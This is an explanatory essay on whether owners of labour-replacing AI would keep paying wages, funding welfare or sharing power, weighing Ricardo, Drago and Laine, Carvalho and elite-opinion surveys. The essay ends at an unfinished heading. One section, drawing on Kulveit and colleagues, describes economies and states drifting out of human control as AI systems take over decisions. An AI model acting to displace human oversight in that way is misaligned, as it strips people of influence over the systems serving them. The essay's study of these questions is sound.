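# Would elites still pay people once AI can do the work? The ruling-class preference argument and its critics

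## The claim and the terms it uses

The ruling-class preference argument holds that once artificial intelligence (AI) and robots can do nearly all paid work at lower cost than people, the few who own or control the machines would have no reason to pay workers, fund welfare or share power, and might well prefer to rule without doing so. Economists have long asked why the owners of machines would pay anyone else if the machines did the work. Some critics answer that such rulers would spoil the society they have to live in. Others deny that there is a "ruling class" with a single preference on the matter.

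People who say "they won't pay us" may mean that nobody will offer jobs, that nobody will fund pensions, or that elections will stop mattering. They may blame economic calculation or ill will. Someone can believe one of these predictions and doubt the others.

### Why employers pay wages now

*By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* defines labour as human mental and physical effort that produces something of value. Capital consists of the things people have built to produce other things, such as factories, data centres and software, along with the money that can pay for them.

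An employer pays a wage because the worker adds more than they cost and has other offers. Suppose a bookkeeper is worth $60,000 a year to a firm, and a rival firm would pay $45,000. The first firm won't pay more than $60,000 and the bookkeeper won't accept less than $45,000, so the wage falls between the two. The firm doesn't have to care about the bookkeeper to pay this wage. Now suppose a program can keep the same books for $2,000 a year. The most the firm will pay a person for the job falls to about $2,000, and the rival's offer falls too, because the rival can buy the same program.

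The bookkeeper can now only hope for a different job that the program cannot do. Past automation usually left such jobs because it took over only particular tasks within an industry. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, by the research group Epoch AI, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as technology that can stand in for human workers in all labour tasks, which would include any new tasks created in the future. The term "labour-replacing AI" is slightly looser, covering AI and robots that can do nearly all paid work, but it also requires that they cost less than people, because a robot plumber that costs more than a human one would not replace anyone.

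In late 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out long jobs on their own, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Sun (2026) reported in a *New York Times* essay, *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?*, that OpenAI's models were already winning over 80 percent of comparisons with human professionals on a test covering 44 occupations. People still do most paid work, especially physical work, so the argument starts from a condition that the world has not yet reached.

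### Hiring, income and political power

An elite can do three separate things for other people: hire them, give them income without work, and share political power with them. A British mill owner in the 1820s hired hundreds of people who had no vote. A retired teacher today has no employer, draws a pension and votes. A king with oil wells can hand out money without holding elections.

Giving people income without work is mostly done through redistribution, which moves income or wealth from those who have more to those who have less by tax, transfer or public service. For example, a tax on company profits can pay for free school meals. A universal basic income (UBI) is a form of redistribution that pays everyone regularly whether or not they work, such as $1,000 a month to every adult. Public goods are a different kind of spending. They benefit everyone in a place whether or not they paid,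 as a flood wall protects every house behind it. An owner who cares nothing for the neighbours might still pay for the wall because it protects the owner's house too.

Many writers treat these acts as a chain, in which people who have the first can extract the others. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a version in which national power depends on a strong economy, which benefits from an educated and fairly independent workforce. As that workforce grows stronger, it presses for the vote, and voters then press for a share of the wealth. A commenter under *Sense making about extreme power concentration*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, applies the reasoning in reverse, arguing that democracy exists mainly because people are necessary for skilled labour and for fighting wars. If that need disappears, the commenter argues,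 no force will be left that is both strong enough to bring in a UBI and interested in doing so.

That is a serious argument, but it depends on more than the observation that employers will not hire people they do not need. It also requires that the need for workers and soldiers brought about democracy and that democracy cannot outlive that need. The second does not follow from the first, because an institution can persist for reasons other than those that created it. Another commenter in the same discussion thought the account worked well for the history of democracy and for poor countries today, but doubted that it applies to a world with enough resources to make everyone somewhat rich.

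### The incentive version and the preference version

The claim also has two versions, which differ on why payment would stop. In the incentive version, elites would stop paying people because they would gain nothing by it, whatever they feel about them. In the stronger preference version, elites would prefer to rule without paying or depending on other people.

A little notation makes the gap easier to see. Let *R* be what an owner gets back from paying people, in work done, goods sold or riots avoided. Let *G* be the weight of the owner's own feelings about them, positive for goodwill and negative for dislike. Let *C* be the cost. The owner pays when

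*R* + *G* > *C*.

In the incentive version, labour-replacing AI pushes *R* towards zero, while in the preference version *G* is below zero. Both *R* and *G* influence people inside the AI companies today. A researcher who had worked at two leading laboratories told Sun that some people there care about jobs and inequality because they care about people, while others expect insurrection and think that would be bad for business.

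*The benevolence of the butcher* clearly states the incentive version. In its hypothetical, some 10,000 people own all the AI and robots. They could trade the goods their machines make among themselves and leave everyone else to fend for themselves. This arrangement would work for the owners, and it wouldn't require any of them to be cruel. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has proposed a UBI funded by a tax on capital. The essay argues that such a scheme would depend on the owners' goodwill. Its title refers to Adam Smith's remark that we do not expect our dinner from the butcher's benevolence.

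Evidence for this version is easy to find, but it does not support the other one. Sun reports that the payments company Block laid off nearly half its employees in March 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, cited what AI coding agents had made possible, and the share price rose 25 percent in after-hours trading. This is decent evidence that firms and investors will drop workers when they think software can do the job, though Sun also quotes an economist who thinks some firms cut jobs merely because others are doing so. It does not show whether Dorsey or any shareholder would vote against a pension for the people who lost their jobs, let alone enjoy a world in which those people had nothing. People can stop paying for work they no longer need without any hostility to the workers. Nor does hostility mean that they will stop paying, since a ruler who despises the peasants will still feed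 them while the harvest depends on them.

The two versions also differ when giving becomes cheap. If AI makes owners enormously rich, *C* becomes a small fraction of their wealth, and slight goodwill is enough to keep everyone else comfortable. The incentive version then holds only if goodwill is even weaker, or if competition makes owners who give lose ground to owners who reinvest everything. The phrase "whatever they feel" in its definition is therefore a stronger claim than it appears. The preference version avoids this problem, because an owner with a negative *G* would refuse to pay even if it cost nothing. But it needs evidence about what powerful people want, and their behavior under present incentives is a poor guide to that.

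A 2026 exchange was about *G* alone. The LessWrong writer cousin_it argued that a future under one or a few humans with obedient, very powerful AI would probably turn out terribly. A reply, *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), was guardedly optimistic. It argued that people tend to become better in good circumstances, and that near-perfect power and knowledge are the best circumstances there are. Both sides assume that the rulers could do as they liked.

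### Who counts as an elite

An elite is a small group whose wealth or office gives it large influence over a society. Economic elites own assets and political elites govern. Some people do both, but many do only one. Executives complicate this division because they run companies that mostly belong to others. A shareholder may want higher dividends, an executive may want to keep the job, and a minister may want tax revenue, public order and factories that can make missiles in a war.

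*No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, an essay from 2026, takes this division to an extreme. It describes a pyramid with AIs and robots doing all the work at the base, the state at the top, and a very thin layer of shareholders between them. Executives hold ceremonial posts, because AIs do the organising. The shareholders' wealth consists of legal claims that the state enforces and can therefore cancel. At present, a government that seizes companies suffers for it later, because the people who run them stop working hard if they expect to lose the proceeds. Machines would keep working, so the essay argues that in a serious war the state would take the assets.

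The essay admits that its case depends on one disputed point, whether the rich already control the state, and does little to settle it. But the example shows that "elites would stop paying" is ambiguous, since it could be true of shareholders and false of ministers. In the essay, the state taxes the machine economy and pays welfare to the unemployed before the machines displace the politicians as well.

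### From Ricardo to the "permanent underclass"

The incentive version is about two centuries old. The English economist David Ricardo had believed that machinery was good for every class, but he said he had changed his mind in a chapter he added to *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821. He gives the example of a capitalist with £20,000, who has £7,000 in buildings and tools and spends £13,000 a year on wages. The workers produce goods worth £15,000, which leaves a profit of £2,000. One year the capitalist has half the men build a machine. They produce a machine worth £7,500, while the other half produce £7,500 of food and necessaries. The capitalist still takes his £2,000 profit, which leaves £5,500 for wages, down from £13,000. Many of the workers have become, in Ricardo's word, "redundant".

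Ricardo defines a society's gross income as its whole product, including wages, and its net income as what is left for owners. Provided that the net income holds up, he asks, "of what importance is it to the capitalist" whether the gross income is £3,000 or £15,000? The capitalist therefore has no reason to object, and Ricardo presents him as indifferent rather than malicious.

Ricardo did not conclude that anyone should discourage machines. He expected them to be introduced gradually, and he thought that cheaper goods would let capitalists save more and hire again. He also noticed that workers have a stake in how the rich spend, since a landlord who keeps servants like "an ancient baron" employs more people than one who buys fine furniture. He assumed that machinery "cannot be worked without the assistance of men", which labour-replacing AI would make false. Liu (2025), in *What is the Future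 of Work in the Generative AI Era?*, concludes that full employment, on Ricardo's account, depends entirely on new jobs making up for lost ones, and that this compensation could dwindle.

Peter Frase applied the idea to politics in *Four Futures*, a 2011 essay for the socialist magazine *Jacobin*. He assumed full automation and described four scenarios, based on whether resources are abundant or scarce and whether society is equal or hierarchical. He called the combination of scarcity and hierarchy "exterminism". Under capitalism, he argued, owners and workers have opposed interests but depend on each other. Automation ends the owners' dependence on workers, but the owners still fear a large, poor and superfluous population. They can buy off the poor, though that may only encourage further demands, or retreat behind walls that may fail. The last possibility is to kill the poor. The P2P Foundation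 Wiki's *Four Futures* entry gives the same four scenarios for Frase's 2016 book.

Frase also argues that the rich enjoy status and power over others, which is why fund managers who already have more than they could ever spend keep seeking more. In his scenario that combines hierarchy with abundance, this taste might lead the rich to hire crowds of servants they don't need, much like Ricardo's baron. Wanting to dominate people is different from wanting to be rid of them, and it could even keep some of them in work, though on poor terms.

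Noah Smith (2014), in *Drones will cause an upheaval of society*, extended the argument to military force. Guns were cheap and took little training, so for centuries military success depended on motivating large numbers of ordinary people, and even Stalin and Mao had to win some of them over. Smith argued that once robot armies cost less than infantry, a small elite can ignore everyone else. He found the day when the richest 1 percent no longer fear other people more frightening than the day when they no longer need them. He thought redistribution would then fail, because it requires taxing the rich, who would have the robots. Most of this is the incentive version of the argument. But Smith also wrote that humans often like to dominate, marginalise or slaughter one another, which is a claim about preference, and he offered much less support for it than for the military argument. He presented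 his argument as a thought exercise, and said only that it "might have been the gun" that freed ordinary people.

By 2025 and 2026 the idea had a popular name, the "permanent underclass", meaning people left without economic value or prospects after full automation. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine had also set out a more developed theory, which they call the "intelligence curse". Sun traces "underclass" to the 1960s, when Americans began to use it for factory workers left behind by the postwar automation boom. In the new version, people have a few years to build up wealth before AI fixes everyone in their present class. Sun adds that most economists and AI experts do not expect this to happen. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, worries more about power than pay. He has said that democracy's balance of power rests on the average person "having leverage through creating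 economic value". When Sun asked Jack Clark, Amodei's co-founder, whether a permanent underclass was coming, Clark called it "a societal choice".

Scott Alexander, in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026), observes that the people spreading the phrase are mostly well-off residents of Silicon Valley who fear missing out on a fortune. He thinks rule by a few oligarchs is unlikely and would be tolerable. He points out that Amodei has pledged to give away 10 percent of his wealth, and jokes that with whole galaxies to share out, the worst case is owning a moon. The argument about *C* behind the joke succeeds against the incentive version if even a few of the very rich keep such promises and nobody stops them, but it is much weaker against the preference version. It also concerns only income, since the owner of the moon would have no say in who rules the galaxy. The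 underclass story, as Sun describes it, has people living on "welfare scraps", so it predicts the end of hiring but assumes that some redistribution continues.

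## The case that owners of AI would have no reason to pay anyone

The underclass story leaves people some welfare to live on. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that by default most of the welfare would go too. They write about "powerful actors", meaning large organisations such as states and corporations that command significant resources. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion, in which "provision" covers everything these actors supply to people, from wages to schools and pensions:

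1. Powerful actors provide for people because people bring them revenue or can threaten their hold on power.
2. Labour-replacing AI ends the revenue, because machines do the work that employers used to profit from and states used to tax.
3. AI policing and weapons end the threat, because a ruler no longer needs human soldiers to put down a revolt.
4. So provision stops.

The conclusion follows only if powerful actors have no other reason to provide for people. Drago and Laine seem to accept this, since *The Intelligence Curse* denies that such actors care about anyone "out of the goodness of their heart". In the previous section's notation, the argument holds that *R* falls to zero, but it also requires *G*, the owner's goodwill, to be smaller than the cost *C*.

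Yet the same book gives three reasons why states have come to care more about their people over the past few centuries: the moral and political changes that followed the Enlightenment, growing wealth, and the incentives in the first premise. Drago and Laine expect AI to increase wealth and to have "some complicated effect" on morals. By their own account, then, losing the incentives would remove one of the three reasons. They may be right that it is the main one, but the book does not measure how much the other two would keep states caring about their people without it.

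### From the firm to the state

The theory starts with companies. Laptops made office workers more productive in the 2000s, but a laptop could not do an analyst's job, so companies kept hiring analysts. Drago and Laine imagine running a company in 2030, when an AI system finishes any task 20 percent faster and 10 percent better than a junior employee and costs $10,000 a year. A chief executive who kept the junior staff out of fondness would lose badly to a rival that replaced its own.

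Drago and Laine describe a process they call "pyramid replacement", in which companies hire fewer graduates, then none, and then lay off junior staff. The layoffs move up the ranks until only the top executives are left, and in a few firms the board may decide that AI would do their jobs better too. Regulation, unions and inertia could slow this down, and Drago and Laine think executives might keep an advantage in taste and long-range planning for years.

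Rich people currently depend on others for more than routine work, as Laine argued in an essay on capital after AGI that Drago and Laine include in revised form. Money can easily buy a factory, but exceptional people are hard to hire because they are rare, it takes talent to recognise them, and many care more about a mission than a salary. Investors therefore give large sums to a few founders and hope they succeed. With AI, anyone who had enough computing power could copy an AI that was a brilliant researcher, and the copies would work on whatever their owner liked. Money would buy results more easily than ever, while most people would lose their main source of bargaining power. Newcomers could no longer overtake old fortunes through hard work or better ideas, so whoever held the capital when work became fully automated might keep it permanently.

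That argument is about power, and it holds even if no one goes hungry. In the essay's best case, the future looks like a richer and more unequal Norway, where everyone lives well but people without capital cannot affect the wider world.

The argument extends from firms to states because states depend on taxes. A government that taxes wages has a reason to raise them, and so to build schools, roads and reliable courts. When firms stop paying wages, that government has to rely on taxing companies. According to *The Intelligence Curse*, corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of the average government's revenue in 2022 across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Drago and Laine expect this share to grow until the budgets of rich countries resemble those of oil states, their model for how governments treat people they do not need to tax. A school would then cost money without producing taxpayers.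 Even if parents strongly preferred a human teacher, that would give the state no financial reason to fund the school.

This step of the argument lacks a pressure on states equivalent to the competition that firms face. A firm that keeps staff it does not need will lose customers to cheaper rivals, perhaps within a few years. But a ministry that keeps schools it does not need has no such rivals, and governments often maintain unprofitable things for generations.

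### Competition between states

Drago and Laine see rivalry between countries as a reason not to pay people. The money for a basic income would come largely from taxes on AI companies, and they argue that a state that spent the revenue this way "could fall behind other states".

*The Intelligence Curse* supports this with a model from *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), by MacInnes and colleagues. The model scores every possible society on how well its people live and how well it competes with other societies. Those that compete too badly do not survive. A new technology makes new kinds of society possible. If the most competitive of these treat people well, as happened with industry, life improves for people in the societies that survive. But if they treat people badly, they raise the level of competitiveness needed to survive, and kinder societies disappear because they can't meet it. This can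 happen even when the same technology would have allowed people in a kind society to live better than ever.

The historical example is the shift from bronze to iron weapons. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite in chariots could have bronze weapons, and that elite dominated the battlefield and everyone else. Ironworking later allowed states to arm a large part of the population, which spread power more widely and reduced economic inequality.

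How much a basic income would handicap a state depends on how the state sets the payment. Suppose two countries each have an AI economy worth 100 units. The first reinvests everything and grows by 30 percent a year. The second gives its citizens a tenth of each year's growth, so it grows by 27 percent a year, and after thirty years its economy is half the size of its rival's. That could be fatal in a war. If the second country instead pays its citizens a fixed 3 units a year, equal to a tenth of the first year's growth, the payment soon becomes trivial relative to the economy, and the country never falls more than 10 percent behind.

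So a state that raises its basic income in line with the economy is at a much greater competitive disadvantage than one that guarantees a fixed standard of living. Drago and Laine answer arguments from abundance by saying that neither greed nor competitive pressure has a natural stopping point. They note that geopolitical tensions have risen sharply even though the world is richer than ever. That is a reason to expect governments to begrudge even small sums, but it does not show that a government that paid them would lose to its rivals.

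### Strikes, soldiers and votes

A strike works because it costs the owner money. If a plant earns $200,000 a day, a ten-day walkout costs $2 million, and a pay rise may be cheaper. *The benevolence of the butcher* treats capital as a multiplier of labour. A machine can make one worker a thousand times as productive, but it produces nothing without a worker, so the owner still needs one. An owner whose machines run without workers can ignore a strike because the strikers' labour is no longer needed.

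The essay argues that revolts would probably fail too, because a robot army would shoot without hesitation and would not turn against its master out of sympathy. Giving everyone shares in the AI companies probably wouldn't help either, it argues, because the people who control the machines could stop honouring the shares. The essay suggests instead giving each person part of the cryptographic key that encodes orders to the machines, although its author is not sure how to make this work.

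Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe two ways human soldiers and police restrain a government. If it does too much harm to the part of the population they come from, they may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. They can also refuse particular orders. Automated forces would weaken both restraints, and AI surveillance might let a state stop protests before they begin. Drago and Laine add that rulers who make concessions under threat can always go back to repression.

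Some evidence supports the part about surveillance. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) cites work by Beraja and colleagues showing that local governments in China respond to unrest by buying AI facial recognition, and that these purchases quell it. AI can evidently make repression easier. But the cameras help human police find people, which is far less than holding down a country with no human police.

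Voters' power is harder to remove than the threat of rebellion. Drago and Laine list voting alongside threats to the regime as ways people can affect a powerful actor's hold on power. Drones can defeat a rebellion, but they do not change the result of an honest election, and a government that abandoned a jobless majority would presumably lose the next one. Drago and Laine concede much of this. They expect autocracies to give in to the incentive to abandon people, and they think democracy is probably necessary to escape it.

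*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* is more hopeful and calls it "pretty likely" that governments will step in. They could require AIs to obey the state over the company that built them. Voters who reject a wealth tax today might also feel less generous towards "immortal unemployed plutocrats".

For democracies, then, the argument also needs the premise that people who can no longer strike or revolt would lose the vote, or that their votes would stop mattering. Carvalho suggests how this might happen. Income tax revenue would collapse just as more people needed welfare, so the government would have to make a deal with the AI companies to replace it, and the companies would gain a say in public spending. They could also spend their new wealth on lobbying and persuasion, while AI-made virtual worlds kept much of the public distracted. This scenario is plausible, but it involves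 a struggle that the companies might lose, and it is much less certain than the claim that nobody fears a strike by people without jobs.

### The family that leaves the market

Carvalho takes the argument further than Drago and Laine do. He calls his scenario a "tail risk", meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome. In his account, people would reach it by adapting to AI one short-sighted step at a time, perhaps with good intentions, rather than through "a conspiracy".

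The first step in the argument is that AI would end the mutual dependence between classes. People with money have always needed other people's labour and skill, so they have had an interest in keeping workers healthy and educated and in getting along with them. Carvalho thinks this was true even under feudalism. Lords specialised in violence and could not grow their own food, so they gave peasants protection in return for labour. They also relied on stewards, clerks, blacksmiths and butchers, and by tradition they had obligations to the community.

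Carvalho contrasts the lord with the owner in a test proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division. An AI system receives $100,000 and has to research a market, design a product, find a manufacturer and sell the goods. The main human involved is the person who put up the money.

Carvalho next describes how owners could leave the market, using the example of a family that owns a car factory. The family sells cars, spends the profit on food, clothing, cooks and gardeners, and pays corporate, income, payroll and consumption taxes. With sufficiently advanced AI, it could convert the factory to make household robots, which would do the chores and grow food and cotton on the family's land. The family would no longer sell cars or buy food, clothing and household help, so there would be no transactions to tax. It would also stop meeting employees and customers, and Carvalho expects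 it would gradually stop feeling that it shared an identity with them. By then neither self-interest nor sympathy would lead the family to support a basic income, and the state would struggle to fund one.

The point about sympathy matters more than the point about tax, because the incentive version of the argument has trouble with owners so rich that even slight goodwill would lead them to pay people. Carvalho answers that goodwill grows partly out of dependence, so *G* would fall along with *R*. He proposes this mechanism but does not test it.

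The tax argument is weaker than it looks. A family can avoid taxes on transactions by making everything at home, but it cannot hide a factory or a farm. The state could tax the property itself and collect the tax in robots or grain if necessary. The tax base therefore disappears only if the state is already unwilling to tax property or too weak to do so.

A car factory also can't make everything a robot needs. Carvalho himself reports that one company in Taiwan makes 92 percent of the world's advanced processors and that one Dutch company makes the equipment for printing them, so a family that needs chips has to trade with someone. He suggests in a footnote that the new elite might trade only among themselves, but a government that still had power over them could tax that trade too.

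Governments outside the United States could have trouble taxing American AI companies. A company could place its intellectual property in a tax haven and charge its foreign subsidiaries so much for using it that they report little profit. Multinational companies already do this.

### Dependence as a cost in itself

The argument in *The benevolence of the butcher* requires only that owners be indifferent, as does Drago and Laine's. Carvalho describes how owners might become indifferent. In Laine's original essay, people after full automation are more irrelevant than exploitable. Carvalho's most extreme outcome is a tiny elite living in palaces with the rest of humanity gone. Even that outcome starts from efficiency, because once machines can supply the elite's wants with less energy than people use, the elite might see no reason for other people to exist.

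The preference version adds the premise that elites see depending on other people as bad in itself and want to end it. Workers argue, organise and quit. An owner who minded this enough would choose a machine even if it cost more than a worker or did the job worse.

The writer Cory Doctorow asserts this premise most fully. He writes that other people have priorities of their own and that most of us learn to persuade them. He thinks billionaires would rather not have to, and that this made them easy targets for salesmen who promised that AI agents would replace "unreasonable human beings". Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website, quotes him as saying that bosses hate paying workers "more than just about anything else". The premise also has supporters on the American right. The Blaze's *Your tax dollars are building the robot class* calls automation the final fantasy of a ruling class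 "tired of pretending it needs the rest of us".

The desire for profit is enough to explain Doctorow's examples, however, without the premise. He says that workers in Amazon's automated warehouses suffer serious injuries at three times the national rate because the company has to work its expensive machines hard and people are the bottleneck. He also says that Mark Zuckerberg would like chatbots to replace users' friends, because real friends do nothing to maximise the number of advertisements a user sees.

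Better evidence would be employers who knowingly accept worse work to have fewer people around. On his blog, Pluralistic (2026), Doctorow says something close to this, that bosses keep firing people and replacing them with chatbots that do the jobs very badly. But according to Ethics Unwrapped, he also thinks AI companies constantly exaggerate what their products can do so that bosses will buy them. A boss who believed those claims misjudged the quality of the work rather than knowingly accepting worse work to have fewer people around. The progress of AI agents in software also makes it harder to call the products useless.

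Even if elites hate depending on people, this gives them little reason to refuse to pay a basic income, because paying one does not make them depend on the recipients. An owner who automated a company to escape its employees could send each of them a monthly cheque and still not need them. Doctorow describes Sam Altman's plans as such an arrangement, in which machines do all the productive work, the state gives everyone vouchers for the machines' services, and people live at the owners' sufferance.

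If owners dislike depending on other people, we should therefore expect them to stop hiring, and perhaps to end elections, since rulers have to persuade voters. To explain why they would also end redistribution, the preference version has to assume a harsher motive, such as contempt for the recipients or pleasure in their poverty, and neither Doctorow nor the Blaze column shows that this motive is common.

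### Losing power without anyone choosing it

Kulveit and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming that elites are hostile or even indifferent. They observe that economies, cultures and states currently serve people fairly well, both because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on people to work. In the United States, about 60 percent of GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70 percent of GDP. AI could end this dependence, and people would then also find it harder to steer these systems because they would have less money to spend and no labour to withhold.

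Each decision to hand work to AI could be sensible. A company lets AI choose its suppliers because the AI chooses better. A ministry automates its administration because the machines are cheaper and rival states are doing the same. Managers and officials who insist on keeping people in charge lose ground to those who do not. Generous owners could lose ground to ruthless ones in the same way, even if nobody becomes crueller. As with the two countries, how fast this happens depends on how much the generous owners give away.

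People may or may not end up poor. In the milder form that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably on dividends or a basic income but have less and less influence over anything. In the harsher form, AI businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and people cannot afford necessities even during an economic boom. The owners could lose control too, because the systems would become too fast and complex for any human to direct. Whether a ruling class would prefer to stop paying people would then matter much less, because it would no longer be in charge.

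*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this paper and a similar one, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. They do, but so does any argument that starts from labour-replacing AI. A more specific problem is that Kulveit and colleagues move quickly from systems that no longer need people to systems that no longer serve them. Elected governments already support many people who will never work again, such as the very old. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that those governments still depend on everyone else.

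They also think redistribution could make matters worse. A state that depends on taxes from its citizens needs them to be productive and cooperative, which gives them some leverage over it. If the state instead collects the wealth that AI produces and hands it out, citizens lose that leverage, and the state gains power over them because it can threaten to stop the payments.

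## The case that such rule would spoil the society the rulers live in

Drago and Laine describe powerful actors who get revenue from other people or fear them. Rich people also live among other people. They catch the same diseases and walk the same streets, and they rely on strangers for football, films, medical discoveries and conversation. If everyone else became destitute, a rich person would lose some of these benefits, even if machines ran the house perfectly. A selfish rich person might therefore pay to keep other people healthy, educated and reasonably content.

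The degradation critique holds that *R*, what an owner gets back from paying people, includes the pleasure of living in a decent society, and that this part of *R* remains even if AI replaces their labour. If so, elites would still gain something by paying people, contrary to the incentive version. The critique also has some force against the preference version, since an owner who dislikes poor people may dislike squalor and epidemics even more.

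Nobody seems to have worked this argument out for AI. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* comes closest, remarking that a static society under permanent rulers would feel lifeless. That is a moral complaint, which gives the rulers no selfish reason to change anything. So a critic has to build the case from older work on why rich people paid for sewers and schools.

The critic would do best to start with the limits on what an owner can personally consume. Someone worth $500 billion can't eat more dinners than someone worth $5 billion, but both still benefit from living in a city that is safe to walk in, among people who write good novels or play chess well enough to be worth beating. These things depend on millions of people having enough food, schooling and free time to become good at something. If an owner could have all this for one percent of a year's income, refusing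 would be a bad bargain even for a purely selfish owner. This argument doesn't assume that owners need workers or customers, or that they fear revolt.

Hossain, Moore and colleagues (1999), in *Elites, Poverty, and Development*, suggest a test for whether rich people want others to be poor. Builders earn more after a hurricane, but they have a vested interest in hurricanes only if they would rather live in a backward country that hurricanes regularly wreck than in a prosperous country without them. Similarly, an employer who profits from cheap labour may still prefer a country with no poor people. Hossain and colleagues allow for exceptions in societies with visible ranks, where some groups feel worse off when the people just below them begin to go to school or dress better.

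### Cholera, vagrants and schools

Much of the historical evidence comes from the Dutch sociologist Abram de Swaan. In *Zorg en de staat* (1989), the Dutch edition of *In Care of the State* (1988), he argues that welfare states grew mainly out of conflicts between elites, who wanted to ward off the threat from the poor and exploit the opportunities they offered.

Cholera is de Swaan's best example of a threat. The wave of 1832 killed 18,000 people in England and, by his figures, as many in Paris alone. It hit the poor hardest, but rich people died too. At first this only made the classes loathe each other. Some slum-dwellers believed that the ruling elite was poisoning them, while the rich blamed the dirty habits of the poor. Gradually, officials and doctors realised that they could not stop an epidemic without cleaning up the slums. Cities set up a tax-funded "medical police" to inspect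 sanitary conditions, which enforced its rules on rich landlords as well as poor tenants.

Fear alone did not produce these reforms. Hossain and colleagues point out that the epidemics of the 1830s led to little lasting sanitary reform. Elites first had to accept how the disease spread, and they needed a government able to act. Elites can evidently misjudge their own interest for decades when accepting the truth would lose them money. The merchants of Hamburg were still resisting the contagion theory in 1892 because accepting it meant quarantines, which were bad for trade.

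The rich also looked after themselves first, moving to better neighbourhoods that usually got sewers and water pipes before anyone else. De Swaan describes how the networks spread until only the poor districts were left, and governments then forced their connection, which by then cost little extra. Until that point, he notes, the unconnected districts went on causing trouble for the richer ones. This fits the critique well, as the rich paid to improve the whole city partly because living in a good neighbourhood did not protect them enough.

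De Swaan explains schools differently. Peasants often spoke a regional dialect and could not read, so officials and businessmen in the capital had to deal with them through local nobles and clergy, who profited from being the only go-betweens. The officials and businessmen backed compulsory schooling in the standard language so that they could govern, employ and sell to peasants directly. If machines do the work, most of that motive disappears, so this account supports Drago and Laine, unlike his account of sewers, which supports their critics.

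Other appeals to elite self-interest divide in the same way. Hossain and colleagues list the arguments that reformers in Europe and America used to persuade the rich: crime, disease, unrest, military weakness, and the benefits of a healthier and more productive population. When Britain recruited for the Boer War, the army turned away 8,000 of 11,000 volunteers as unfit, and the resulting panic helped reformers. An army of machines would not need fit recruits, but crime and disease would still trouble the rich. The economists Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico have argued that British elites widened the vote partly to get more public goods such as sanitation.

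### What elites told interviewers

In the late 1990s a group of researchers began studying whether elites in poorer countries think about poverty as the Victorians did. They interviewed politicians, senior officials, business leaders and others in Bangladesh, Brazil, Haiti, the Philippines and South Africa. Hossain and colleagues describe about 100 interviews each in Bangladesh and South Africa, and Clarke and Sison's *Voices from the Top of the Pile* (2003) draws on 80 in the Philippines. In the *Introduction* to the resulting book, *Elite Perceptions of Poverty and Inequality* (2005), Reis and Moore raise the concern that people may not tell interviewers their true views.

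Most of these elites did not see the old threats of crime, epidemics, military weakness and unrest as reasons to reduce poverty, and most doubted that public action could solve it. In Bangladesh, 72 percent of those interviewed thought that more than half the population was poor, but almost half saw no link between poor migrants and rising crime. They blamed serious crime on gangs with political connections. When interviewers asked about tuberculosis and bad living conditions, the Bangladeshi elites all replied that smoking caused the disease. South African elites were surprised to be asked whether they worried about catching diseases from the poor.

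This should trouble defenders of the degradation critique, because these elites already depended on the poor less than the Victorians had. Hossain and colleagues observe that many lived from politics, trade or banking and employed few poor people, and that modern armies did not need the poor in large numbers. Their position was therefore roughly similar to that of owners who need no workers at all. The Bangladeshi elites saw the poor as honest people struggling against harsh odds, and felt obliged to help relatives, servants and people from their home villages, but they showed almost no support for a publicly funded safety net.

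Hossain and colleagues were still optimistic. They thought elites would respond to the argument that educating the poor helps the economy grow, since many of those they interviewed valued growth and saw a lack of education as the main cause of poverty. If AI replaced human labour, however, educating the poor would no longer do much for growth.

A defender of the critique can reply that the interviewed elites were wrong about their interests, and on disease that may be true. Hossain and colleagues cite the World Health Organization's warnings that old infections were returning in drug-resistant forms. But this turns the critique into an argument about what elites ought to want, which predicts their behaviour only if they notice their mistake.

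Some members of Brazil's elite have made the degradation critique about their own lives. López, Moraes Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Economic and cultural determinants of elite attitudes toward redistribution*, analysed 56 interviews with Brazilian politicians, civil servants and business leaders, 42 of them from 1999 and the rest from 2012 and 2013. Of the 56, 49 described some way inequality harmed people like themselves, and 39 mentioned violence or crime. A congressman asked what the fun was in "living inside a bulletproof car" in a gated community. A business leader with a flat in New York said he walked in the street there but on a treadmill in São Paulo.

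They also said they favoured redistribution, and nearly all called it necessary. To see whether the one belief led to the other, López and colleagues surveyed 544 members of the elite in Brazil, South Africa and Uruguay between 2013 and 2015. They asked about ten policies, including free schooling, unemployment insurance and a universal basic income, and scored each person from 0 to 1 by how many the person found both desirable and workable.

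After López and colleagues allowed for other differences, people who named a consequence of poverty that could threaten their own safety scored only 0.01 to 0.02 higher than those who did not, a gap that could easily be chance. The gap was larger for those who thought that most voters were uninformed and irrational, who scored 0.13 lower in Brazil and 0.10 lower in South Africa. In Uruguay, where far fewer people held this view, the gap was 0.03 and could also be chance. Many of the Brazilians interviewed thought that politicians would use welfare to buy the votes of ignorant people, so the money would do no good.

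López and colleagues admit that their measure of perceived harm was crude, because it recorded only whether people mentioned a threat, not how much it bothered them. The result still counts against any simple version of the critique, since people can see that poverty is spoiling their lives and yet not support much that would reduce it. The critique might survive if AI could run a welfare programme honestly and show where every dollar went, because some of the distrust might then fade.

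### Does inequality make the well-off unhappy?

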